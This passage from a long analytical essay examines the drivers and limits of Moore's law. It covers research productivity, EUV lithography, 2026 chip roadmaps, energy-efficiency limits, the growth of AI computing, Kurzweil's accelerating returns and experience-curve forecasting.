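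In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Christophe Lécuyer gives Intel a larger role. He describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to direct research, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel depended on other firms for its materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law across the industry and helped establish the roadmaps. Lécuyer argues that they helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s by managing the roadmaps.

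Three episodes help to separate these explanations. In the first decade, the number of components per chip doubled every year, although hardly anyone was using Moore's forecast as a plan. Moore later said he did not think anybody was basing a business on his 1975 revision. The early growth therefore cannot have been a self-fulfilling prophecy and must have had other causes, such as the falling cost per component that Moore had described in 1965.

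In the 1990s the gap between nodes shortened from three years to two. SEMATECH had made faster introductions an explicit goal in 1992, while silicon itself had not changed. Flamm notes that competition from Korea and Taiwan was also growing, so the roadmaps may not fully explain the change. Either explanation counts against Kelly's view, because both causes were human actions.

In the 2000s, the industry missed its shared target for clock speed, even though companies had strong reasons to meet it, because chips would have become too hot. A shared expectation could change the pace of progress only within the range that physics allowed. Brock's comparison with legislation therefore fits the roadmap years best, as long as we think of the legislators as choosing among physically possible rates of progress.

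### Whether it was one law

The economist Arnold Kling's *The Pessimist* quotes a more basic objection from the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, that "strictly speaking there is no such Law." In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi argues that people stretched a statement about the cheapest number of components per chip to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Tuomi concludes that later writers smoothed over irregularities in the history and created facts when they needed them, a conclusion that also circulated in the mailing-list post *An Abstract from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*.

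Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, because he could not find products from those years that came close to the limit of possible complexity. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without making clear that it showed only the most complex chips, so readers could easily take it for a history of ordinary ones. Moore had expected growth in complexity to slow gradually, after the charge-coupled memories then in development used up the gains from clever design. Those memories failed because natural background radiation caused errors in them, and growth slowed almost at once. His prediction of a doubling every two years turned out about right, although the reason he gave for it was wrong.

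The quoted doubling time also changed. Moore first gave one year and later two. The popular figure of 18 months has no clear origin, though Flamm notes that it is midway between Moore's two figures and matches a fourfold increase in DRAM capacity every three years. Measurements of 43 DRAM chips sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s give a doubling time of 26 months. Over 20 years, a quantity grows about 10,000-fold if it doubles every 18 months, but about 600-fold if it doubles every 26 months.

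Part of that gap comes from measuring different things. The 18-month doubling time is for memory bits per chip, and the 26-month one is for transistors per square millimetre. Chips also grew in area, so bits per chip rose faster than transistor density. Each measure grew fairly regularly once someone had defined it, which weakens the charge that the law fits any data. Tuomi's objection is strongest against forecasters who apply the faster doubling time from one measure to another.

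### Eighteen times the researchers

A regular curve could still have been easy to produce. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, test this by comparing the growth of chip density with the research behind it. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The estimated number of researchers is the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers divided by the pay of highly skilled workers. Dividing by pay keeps higher salaries from being counted as more research. Research productivity is constant if the same number of researchers can keep growth constant, and falling if that takes more and more of them.

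By one estimate, doubling transistor density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Because density kept growing at the same rate, each researcher was contributing less than an eighteenth as much to that growth. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in research productivity as about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. The figure of 18 is approximate because company research budgets also pay for other work, such as designing particular products.

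One reply is that the comparison uses the wrong unit. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense as in 1970. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. The commentary questions why a 25-fold rise in researchers should surprise anyone. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity rose enormously.

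The arithmetic is right, but the forecasts depend on a constant percentage growth rate, and Bloom and colleagues measure the research effort needed to maintain it. If researchers had only been repeating a known recipe, a constant number of them might have maintained that rate. The reply does show that the extra effort was small compared with its results. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same point with a remark he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

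The constant growth rate may be partly a result of the schedule. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel could have stayed on the expected curve by adjusting its research spending as the difficulty rose and fell. He had no direct evidence, but the idea fits an industry that set its targets first and then looked for ways to reach them. Keeping to a schedule this way also requires a growing market to pay for the research. Flamm reports that semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of US economic output in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997. Makers of a new type of hardware with flat sales could not raise their research effort 18-fold in the same way.

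Some of the effort went into replacing the design gains that Moore expected to run out. For about a decade, DRAM makers mostly shrank the cell design of the mid-1970s. From the late 1980s they began building cells in three dimensions and adding layers of wiring. By Flamm's figures, a typical DRAM generation held four times as many bits as the one before. Finer printing contributed a factor of 2, larger chips 1.4, and better design the remaining 1.4. Design supplied about a quarter of the doublings, less than in Moore's 1975 analysis. Flamm calculates that better design sped up the long-run fall in cost from 21% to 30% a year.

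### Fifteen years late: extreme-ultraviolet light

Lithography gives the clearest example of a goal that was easy to state and hard to reach. The finest pattern of parallel lines that a single exposure can print follows a standard formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k₁ depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The best tools of the 2000s used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised NA to 1.35. Their smallest possible half-pitch was 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres.

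Engineers therefore knew they wanted a shorter wavelength. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, has a theoretical resolution limit of about 10 nanometres with a numerical aperture of only 0.33. In 1986, the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita reported the first images made with EUV light. The industry expected to use it in production as early as 2004, according to Mack, but it was still not ready in 2015.

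Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror consists of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a very good one reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left, so the source has to be extremely bright. The method that eventually worked was to fire a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning each droplet into a hot gas that gives off the right wavelength.

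For years these light sources were far too weak, which made the machines too slow to be affordable for most factories. The Dutch toolmaker ASML reached the target of about 250 watts in 2017, after Intel, TSMC and Samsung had invested in the company to support the work. Chipmakers began using its machines for mass production in 2018 and 2019, about 15 years later than first planned.

Transistors kept shrinking in line with the overall trend even though the industry's most important new tool was 15 years late, because chipmakers had a slow and expensive substitute called double patterning. They print half the lines in one pass and the other half in the gaps between them, which roughly halves the spacing but takes twice as long. By 2015 they were considering three and four passes.

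### A known goal and an unknown solution

Other inventions took almost as long to reach the market. Work on the kind of gate insulator that Intel introduced in 2007 began in the mid-1990s. Researchers at Berkeley developed the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can surround it on three sides, in the late 1990s. Intel put it into production at its 22-nanometre node in 2012. Kyu finds that 12 to 15 years was typical for the roadmaps' breakthroughs.

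A company that failed at this stage could lose its lead. Intel planned its 10-nanometre node for about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into each square millimetre, instead of the usual doubling, while still printing with the older light in multiple passes. By then TSMC, which had attempted a smaller step, was already making chips of similar density. The company that attempted the larger step had also finished later with the 64K memory.

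One argument that progress was mechanical is that the goal was always known. The next generation would have smaller transistors, closer together, at a size the planners had already written down. In this respect the work differed from research in which people do not yet know what they are looking for. Engineers could often tell a decade ahead which part of the manufacturing process would fail, so they could start looking for a solution early.

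But companies that knew the goal still didn't know which solution would work. In the late 1970s, specialists expected printing with light to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive replacements, but improved versions of the old method outlasted them. Moore expected too much of charge-coupled memories, even though he knew what Intel was developing. Companies also relied on inventions they hadn't paid for. Mody describes how Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left much of the basic research to companies such as IBM and RCA.

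Shrinking transistors therefore took considerable creativity, although choosing the goal took little. Researchers building artificial neurons may not have such a clear goal, because they still disagree about which properties of a real neuron they need to copy.

### Faster engineers

If the pace depended on researchers, it should change when the researchers change. Kurzweil had a graph on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same steady trend. In 2001, Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory of advanced AI, asked him why the trend should stay the same once minds with a billion times as much computing power were working on it.

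Kurzweil replied that Moore's law could continue because of machine superintelligence. He also seemed to suggest that progress might become harder at the same rate as the machines became more capable, leaving the curve unchanged. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He notes that Kurzweil answered on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

Yudkowsky's own view is that the doubling time depends on how fast engineers work, and the calendar only appears to matter because human brains run at a constant speed. Suppose computing speed doubles for every 18 months of work that the engineers experience, and the engineers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that 4.5. The total approaches 36 months, by which time the formula gives infinite speed:

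18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36

In continuous form, y is the time the engineers experience, t is ordinary time, and computing speed is e^y. Since their experience passes at the speed of their computers, dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite time C. Yudkowsky expects physical limits to prevent this. He argues only that faster researchers should produce a faster Moore's law, and that anyone who predicts no change needs to explain why.

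The usual answer is that this feedback already exists. Chip engineers have long used the computers their industry makes, so the historical curve includes the benefit of better machines. In a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to perhaps 19 if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and fall to perhaps 17 if they had sealed ones from 2018. In both cases the engineers would still think at human speed, unlike engineers who themselves ran on computers.

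A former Intel employee named Jed replied in the comments that this underestimated the effect. Designers depend on simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Jed estimated that the length of a design cycle would change almost in proportion to computing power. But developing a new manufacturing process requires many physical experiments, and much of that work would not go faster with more computing power. Since the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Jed's account implies a strong feedback for chip design and a much weaker one for Moore's law.

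The stall in clock speeds supports the second half of this. Transistor counts kept growing afterwards, so the speed of a single processor cannot have been the main limit. Bloom and colleagues' findings also partly support Kurzweil's reply. Research effort had to rise 18-fold even though the researchers' computers kept improving, so the problems must have become harder fast enough to offset both the extra people and the better tools. However, this is evidence of how quickly the problems became harder in the past, and it gives no reason to expect them to become harder more quickly when researchers work faster.

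Physical experiments limit Yudkowsky's scenario more directly. If half of an 18-month cycle is building and testing that cannot be sped up, engineers who think a thousand times faster still need just over nine months. Yudkowsky avoids this limit by assuming that robots and sensors speed up along with the engineers.

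## What still grows in 2026, and what drives it

People give the name Moore's law to several quantities that used to grow together. By 2026 they had drifted so far apart that the fastest was doubling nearly twenty times as often as the slowest:

| Quantity | Time to double | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Logic transistors per square millimetre | about 7 years | TSMC, 2026 to 2028 (planned) |
| SRAM bits per square millimetre | about 14 years | TSMC, 2020 to 2028 (planned) |
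| Calculations per joule of energy | about 2.7 years | since 2000 |
| AI computing capacity added per quarter | about 9 months | since 2024 |

The first row is closest to what Moore counted. Most headlines about the growth of AI computing are based on the last row, which depends largely on how much companies spend.

### Transistors and memory bits

TSMC began volume production of its N2 node in the last quarter of 2025, as Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. TSMC planned to start producing an improved version, N2P, in the second half of 2026. These nodes use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides, rather than three as in a FinFET. The next full node, A14, is due to enter mass production in the second half of 2028, according to Shilov (2026) in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*.

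TSMC expects A14 to fit 22% more transistors into a given area than N2P, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*. With two years between the nodes, this gives:

doubling time = 2 / log₂(1.22) ≈ 7 years

A seven-year doubling time may be generous. TSMC describes N2P's advantages over N2 as speed and power, so the starting density was probably already available in late 2025. Counting from then, the same gain takes almost three years, and density doubles every ten years. TSMC has also quoted a density gain of 25%, which would shorten the seven years to about six. The Tribune reports in *TSMC projects mass production of advanced A14 chips by 2028* that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of a gain of almost 20% over the 2-nanometre process, compared with the 100% needed for a two-year Moore's law.

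Power improves at about the same pace. At equal speed, an A14 circuit should draw 23% less power than the same circuit on N2P. Since 22% more transistors fit into the same area, a full chip of the same size would draw 1.22 × 0.77 = 0.94 times as much power. A14 therefore avoids the rise in power per unit area that Dennard and colleagues calculated for shrinking at constant voltage, but it adds far fewer transistors than the generations they described did.

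SRAM, the fast memory built from transistors on the same chip as the logic, has improved more slowly. According to TSMC figures reported by Hardwareluxx, its density rose by 6% from the N5 node to N3E and by 11% from N3E to N2. TSMC expects another 28% at A14, which would bring it to roughly 48 megabits per square millimetre. Together, the three steps would raise density by 51% over about eight years, counting from the start of N5 production in 2020. At that rate, doubling would take about 14 years.

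The A14 step improves SRAM density much more than the two steps before it. If every later node matched it, SRAM density would double in about eight years, counting from the start of N2. But one good step is weak evidence that they will, and TSMC has not yet put A14 into mass production. SRAM density matters more to most digital neuromorphic chips than logic density does, because they store their synapses in SRAM.

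### A roadmap measured in cells

Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops future manufacturing processes with chipmakers, published a roadmap in May 2026. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains how the roadmap measures progress. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a single logic gate. A cell's width depends largely on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Its height depends on how many wires run across it. At N2, the wires are 22 nanometres apart and a cell is six wires high, so its height is 132 nanometres.

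The table below combines those figures with the dates and sizes in TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column is calculated from the relative area of a cell, which is gate pitch multiplied by cell height.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Cells per unit area (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.22 |
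| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.25 |

A 3.25-fold increase over 12 years is 1.7 doublings, or one every seven years, the same pace as TSMC's next step. Reducing cell height supplies 1.4 of those doublings, and moving gates closer together supplies only 0.3. Imec expects the gate pitch to stay at about 42 nanometres from the A10 node, around 2030, until A5. Gate pitch was a main measure of progress for decades, and Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, describes the shift towards cell size as a redefinition of Moore's law.

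Engineers plan to make cells shorter mainly by bringing power in from the back of the wafer and by stacking transistors. Power now comes from the front, through 15 or more layers of metal, where the power lines take up space that signal wires need. Logic cells need two complementary types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A CFET (complementary field-effect transistor) puts one on top of the other. Intel's experiments with CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%, according to Always Be Curious.

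Stacking one type of transistor on top of the other raises density once without raising its yearly rate of growth. Engineers could add more layers, but a third layer adds only 50% to the density of two, and a fourth adds 33% to the density of three. Extra layers also need extra manufacturing steps, so stacking loses some of the cost advantage of printing every part at once.

The dates are also slipping. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said CFETs would not reach commercial use until 2036, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). In mid-2026 imec had suggested about 2033. It had already moved its date for A3 from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*. If A3 slipped another three years, density would double about every nine years instead of every seven. TSMC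 has built a test circuit with about 1,000 CFETs, but no company has announced a date for mass production.

Huawei already sells a phone chip that uses another kind of stacking. According to 凤凰网, the Kirin 9050 Pro folds blocks of logic over one another, which raised its density by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Imec wants to put memory into the interposer, the silicon base that connects the chips in a package. It expects memory density there to rise from about 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre between the N2 node and the A2 node, around 2041. Density would then double every five years, considerably faster than SRAM density on the logic chip has risen.

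### Cost and price

By Moore's original measure, a denser chip counts as progress only if its transistors cost no more than before. While the 10-nanometre node was still in preparation, An Steegen of imec recalled a "happy scaling era" in which each node doubled the number of transistors per area at the same cost. Steegen said the industry had already departed from that pattern 10 to 12 years earlier.

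A14 offers a 22% gain in density over N2P, so the cost per transistor will fall only if a finished A14 wafer costs less than 1.22 times as much as an N2P wafer, assuming equal yields. Chipmakers rarely disclose wafer costs. By Mack's figure, the cost of finished silicon rose about 10% a year in the decade to 2015. Two years at that rate would add 21% and leave the cost per transistor almost unchanged, though the rate is old, so this is only a rough guide.

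Prices can move differently from manufacturing costs. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 in August 2023. The H100 is a GPU, a type of chip that does many simple calculations at once and is widely used for AI. It has 80 billion transistors, so a dollar bought about 2.7 million of them. Five years of electricity for the chip would cost about $3,000. Ho and colleagues add that power costs for such chips were becoming comparable to the marginal cost of making them, which suggests that manufacturing accounted for only a small part of the price.

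Memory prices rose in 2026. A shortage can raise the price of each bit even while the cost of making it falls, and a glut can do the opposite. A curve of computing power per dollar therefore reflects the market as well as the technology.

### How much energy is left to save

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of calculations a computer can do per joule of energy doubles at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues give the doubling time as 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and 2.7 years since. Over a decade, the first rate gives a hundredfold improvement and the second only about thirteenfold. The slowdown fits the end of falling voltages described earlier.

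Smaller transistors alone would not sustain even the slower rate. A 23% cut in power every two years doubles energy efficiency in a little over five years. Over a longer period, TSMC projects that the energy efficiency of high-performance logic will rise by a factor of 2.3 between N3P, which entered production in late 2024, and A12, due in 2029. That is a doubling about every four years, and it includes improvements in design as well as manufacturing.

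To estimate where the improvement must stop, Ho and colleagues add up the two main uses of energy in a calculation, switching transistors and charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch during one calculation. Each switch is also assumed to charge one wire, which has average length L and capacitance C per unit of length. V is the supply voltage.

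Q has a physical lower limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Storing bits reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times more energy. The simplest circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum for N is about 30. The circuits that control a real chip could raise that minimum to 3,000.

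The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per unit length stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Designers can shorten the wires by packing transistors closer together and can lower the voltage, but leakage makes very low voltages impractical. Ho and colleagues allow a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

Repeatedly combining random values from the plausible range for each quantity gives a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit calculations per joule. A multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so 16-bit calculations should take 16 times as much energy, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

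That is 7.7 doublings, or about 21 years at the recent rate. One standard deviation in this estimate is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If conventional chips kept to the recent rate from 2023 on, they would reach the limit between about 2037 and 2050, or later if they slowed down.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only conventional digital chips. It excludes analog circuits, in-memory computing and reversible circuits (which recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat). Some artificial neurons use these methods and could in principle exceed the limit. Digital neurons have less room to do so, because the optimistic end of the estimate already assumes very short wires and leaves out most of the energy used to fetch data. Moving memory next to digital logic therefore mainly helps a chip get closer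 to the limit.

### Taking apart the growth of AI computing

AI computing is growing much faster than any of these technical measures. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold a year in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not appeared in Nvidia's reported sales by July 2026.

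The performance of the leading AI supercomputers also rose about 2.5-fold a year, so their figures can help divide this growth between higher spending and better value. According to Epoch AI, the cost of buying one doubled every 13 months, or rose about 1.9-fold a year. Computing power per dollar therefore rose about 1.3-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.9). Measured in doublings, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth and better value for about 30%. The split may be different for all the AI chips sold since 2024, although the total rate is the same.

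The number of chips gives a second way to divide it. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of Epoch's study, puts the increase in chips per machine at 1.6-fold a year, so the performance of each chip must have risen by 2.5 / 1.6, or almost 1.6-fold. Transistor density that doubles every seven years grows by a factor of 1.1 a year. Put together:

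2.5 ≈ 1.6 (more chips) × 1.1 (denser transistors) × 1.4 (everything else)

By this rough estimate, about half of the doublings come from buying more chips and about a tenth from denser transistors. Density may have grown faster in the years the study covers, which would make its share somewhat larger. The remaining two-fifths come mainly from lower-precision arithmetic, specialised circuits and larger packages. These overlap too much to measure separately each year, but we can see how far each can go.

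**Lower precision.** Many AI systems work well with rough numbers, so chips can store and multiply them using fewer bits. Halving the number of bits cuts the size and energy use of a multiplying circuit to about a quarter. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore cuts both by a factor of about 16, though the whole chip saves less because it still has to move data. After 4 bits, only two more halvings are possible. According to Epoch AI, new number formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use, so a single change can look like a steady trend for several years.

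**Specialised circuits.** A general-purpose processor uses many of its transistors to control which operations run next. A GPU shares that control circuitry among many arithmetic units, and chips built only for AI share it further. Ho and colleagues estimate that more specialisation could reduce the transistors needed for each 16-bit calculation by at most another factor of ten or so. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit calculation it performs per clock tick. If a third of them are used for 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 49,000 per calculation, compared with about 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier. A more specialised chip would also be able to do fewer other kinds of work.

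**Larger packages.** Manufacturers can join several chips so closely that they work almost as one. Intel plans packages from about 120 by 120 millimetres to 240 by 240, which is four times the area, with no date for the largest, according to Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T*. A larger package counts as a better chip in the sum above, but part of the gain comes from using more silicon, which costs money.

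Packaging does save energy in one way, by shortening the distance that data travels. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from separate memory chips takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of calculating with it. But this saving is also limited by how close memory can get to the arithmetic circuits.

### Growth that someone has to buy

Shrinking transistors also became more expensive, as the 18-fold rise in research effort showed. But chipmakers developed each node once and then used it to make many chips. A customer with a fixed budget got more transistors with each new node, and would have kept that gain even if research had stopped. When AI computing grows because companies spend more, a customer with a fixed budget gains nothing, and the next doubling requires doubling the spending again.

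Moravec and Kurzweil forecast how much computing power a fixed sum will buy, so the relevant part of the 2.5-fold annual growth in AI computing is the factor of 1.3 that comes from more computing power per dollar. At that rate, computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. If spending levelled off and the other improvements continued, the doubling time for newly added capacity would also lengthen from nine months to about two and a half years. Similarly, buying twice as many neuromorphic chips provides twice as many artificial neurons, even if the neurons themselves have not improved.

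Spending can rise very quickly for a while because it needs no new invention. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, far faster than any chipmaker could introduce new nodes. But the electricity supply has to grow too. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years while new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips need almost twice as much power as the previous year's. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

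Money is a closer limit. As of June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To keep increasing spending beyond that point, companies have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. A budget that started at 1% of an economy's output and doubled every 13 months would exceed the economy's entire output in just over seven years if that output stayed constant.

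## When exponential trends carry over to other technologies

Chip density now doubles only about every seven years, so computing can keep improving at its old pace only if something besides shrinking transistors drives it. Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one reached its limits. If that is a general rule, artificial neurons could be the next such technology. Researchers have since collected price records for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and found that exponential improvement is common but its speed varies enormously among products.

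### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps people build the next. He counts five ways of building computers since the US census of 1890: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Each time, the next took over, so computing speed per dollar kept rising. On this view, Moore's law is the latest part of a much longer trend.

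He also argues that the trend bends upwards. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. His explanation is a simple feedback model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing:

V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

With constant spending, knowledge grows in proportion to how much already exists, so its growth is exponential. If spending also grows exponentially, the doubling time of knowledge keeps getting shorter.

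The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on silicon. Showing that transistors can't shrink much further doesn't refute it, since relays and valves had limits too. Long data series also give it some support. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six of them in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) and found growth faster than exponential.

### Which machines, and which measure

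The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked machines that fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines only makes the trend clearer, and asked whether any device from 1901 could compete on price and performance with one from 2001. None could, but this shows only that computers improved, not that the improvement accelerated.

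Independent data are a better check. The economist Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates the total gain since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), estimates the gain over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or one doubling every 30 years. Kurzweil's three-year doublings from 1910 to 1950 imply a gain of about 10,000-fold. Both can be roughly right only if nearly all of Kurzweil's gain came in the 1940s, with the first electronic computers, in a jump that a smooth curve through the whole period would hide.

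The years since 2001 test the curve on data that Kurzweil could not have chosen. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's projection gives a doubling time for computing power per dollar of about 14 months in 2001 and under 11 months in 2026. The growth of AI supercomputers described earlier implies a doubling about every two and a half years. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Computing power per dollar has therefore kept growing, as Kurzweil expected, but its growth has not accelerated as he predicted.

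Whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of machines. Kurzweil prefers speed per dollar to transistor counts because it captures improvements in design as well as manufacturing. That is a sensible reason, but a forecaster who can choose among many measures will usually find one that grows exponentially. For example, the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line over more than 30 years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, according to a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

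Even that straight line depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, so the programs' steady rise in rating was also an exponential rise in their odds of winning against a given opponent.

### Why a successor should be ready

Kurzweil's model has no step in which one technology replaces another. He assumes that knowledge turns into computing power at a constant rate, and therefore that engineers will have a successor technology ready when they need one. Kling reports a related complaint from Tuomi, who objects to treating better computers as if they arrived on their own.

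Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, simulate invention as combining existing ideas in pairs, with a 25% chance that a combination works. The stock of ideas then grows by about 12% a year. But if each basic principle can appear only once in any combination, the possibilities eventually run out, since five principles allow only 31 combinations and ten allow 1,023. Growth continues only if science supplies new principles in time. In runs that started with five principles and gained new ones slowly, progress stalled repeatedly and averaged only 4% to 6% a year.

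These numbers come from assumptions, not from the history of computing, so we can't use them to predict when silicon's successor will arrive. But they show that a long exponential trend can depend on a supply of new principles that may run out. The simulation also assumes that inventors make more attempts as the stock of ideas grows, which fits the 18-fold rise in chip researchers.

Kurzweil thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would come next, and he named carbon nanotubes as one way to build them. Chipmakers have begun stacking silicon circuits, but the larger change so far has been to put many processors on each chip, using the same kind of transistor as before.

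### Two formulas and 62 technologies

In 1936, Theodore Wright studied the cost of making aircraft and proposed what people now call an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law suggests a different pattern, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. As formulas:

Moore: cost = A × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

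Here t is time in years, x is the total number of units made so far, and A, B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a typical w of about 0.32. At that value, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

Moore's formula implies that costs fall over time regardless of how much is produced. In Wright's formula, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An industry that has made 100 units and keeps making ten a year takes ten years to double its total and another 20 to double it again, so its costs would fall more and more slowly.

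In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these formulas and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on both cost and production. For every possible pair of dates, they fitted each formula to the data up to the earlier date and compared its forecast for the later date with what happened.

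Wright's formula forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A formula based only on each year's production did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as large factories. The most complicated formula combined Moore's and Wright's. It matched past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

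Moore's and Wright's formulas perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes Moore's, with m = w × g. For example, if w is 0.32 and production grows by 37% a year (g = 0.31), costs fall by about 10% a year under either formula. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) noted that the two need not conflict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one formula's forecast is too high or too low, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount.

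The data therefore cannot show whether production causes costs to fall. To find out, researchers would need many technologies whose production stopped growing, and this database has few. The question matters most for a new device with a small market. If Wright's explanation is correct, the device's cost will fall slowly until it sells in large numbers.

### A forecast with its margin of error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

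y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock has a lasting effect. In the older method, which fits a straight line through the data, costs always return to the line.

Suppose we estimate μ from m yearly changes and forecast τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error is roughly:

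K² × (τ + τ²/m)

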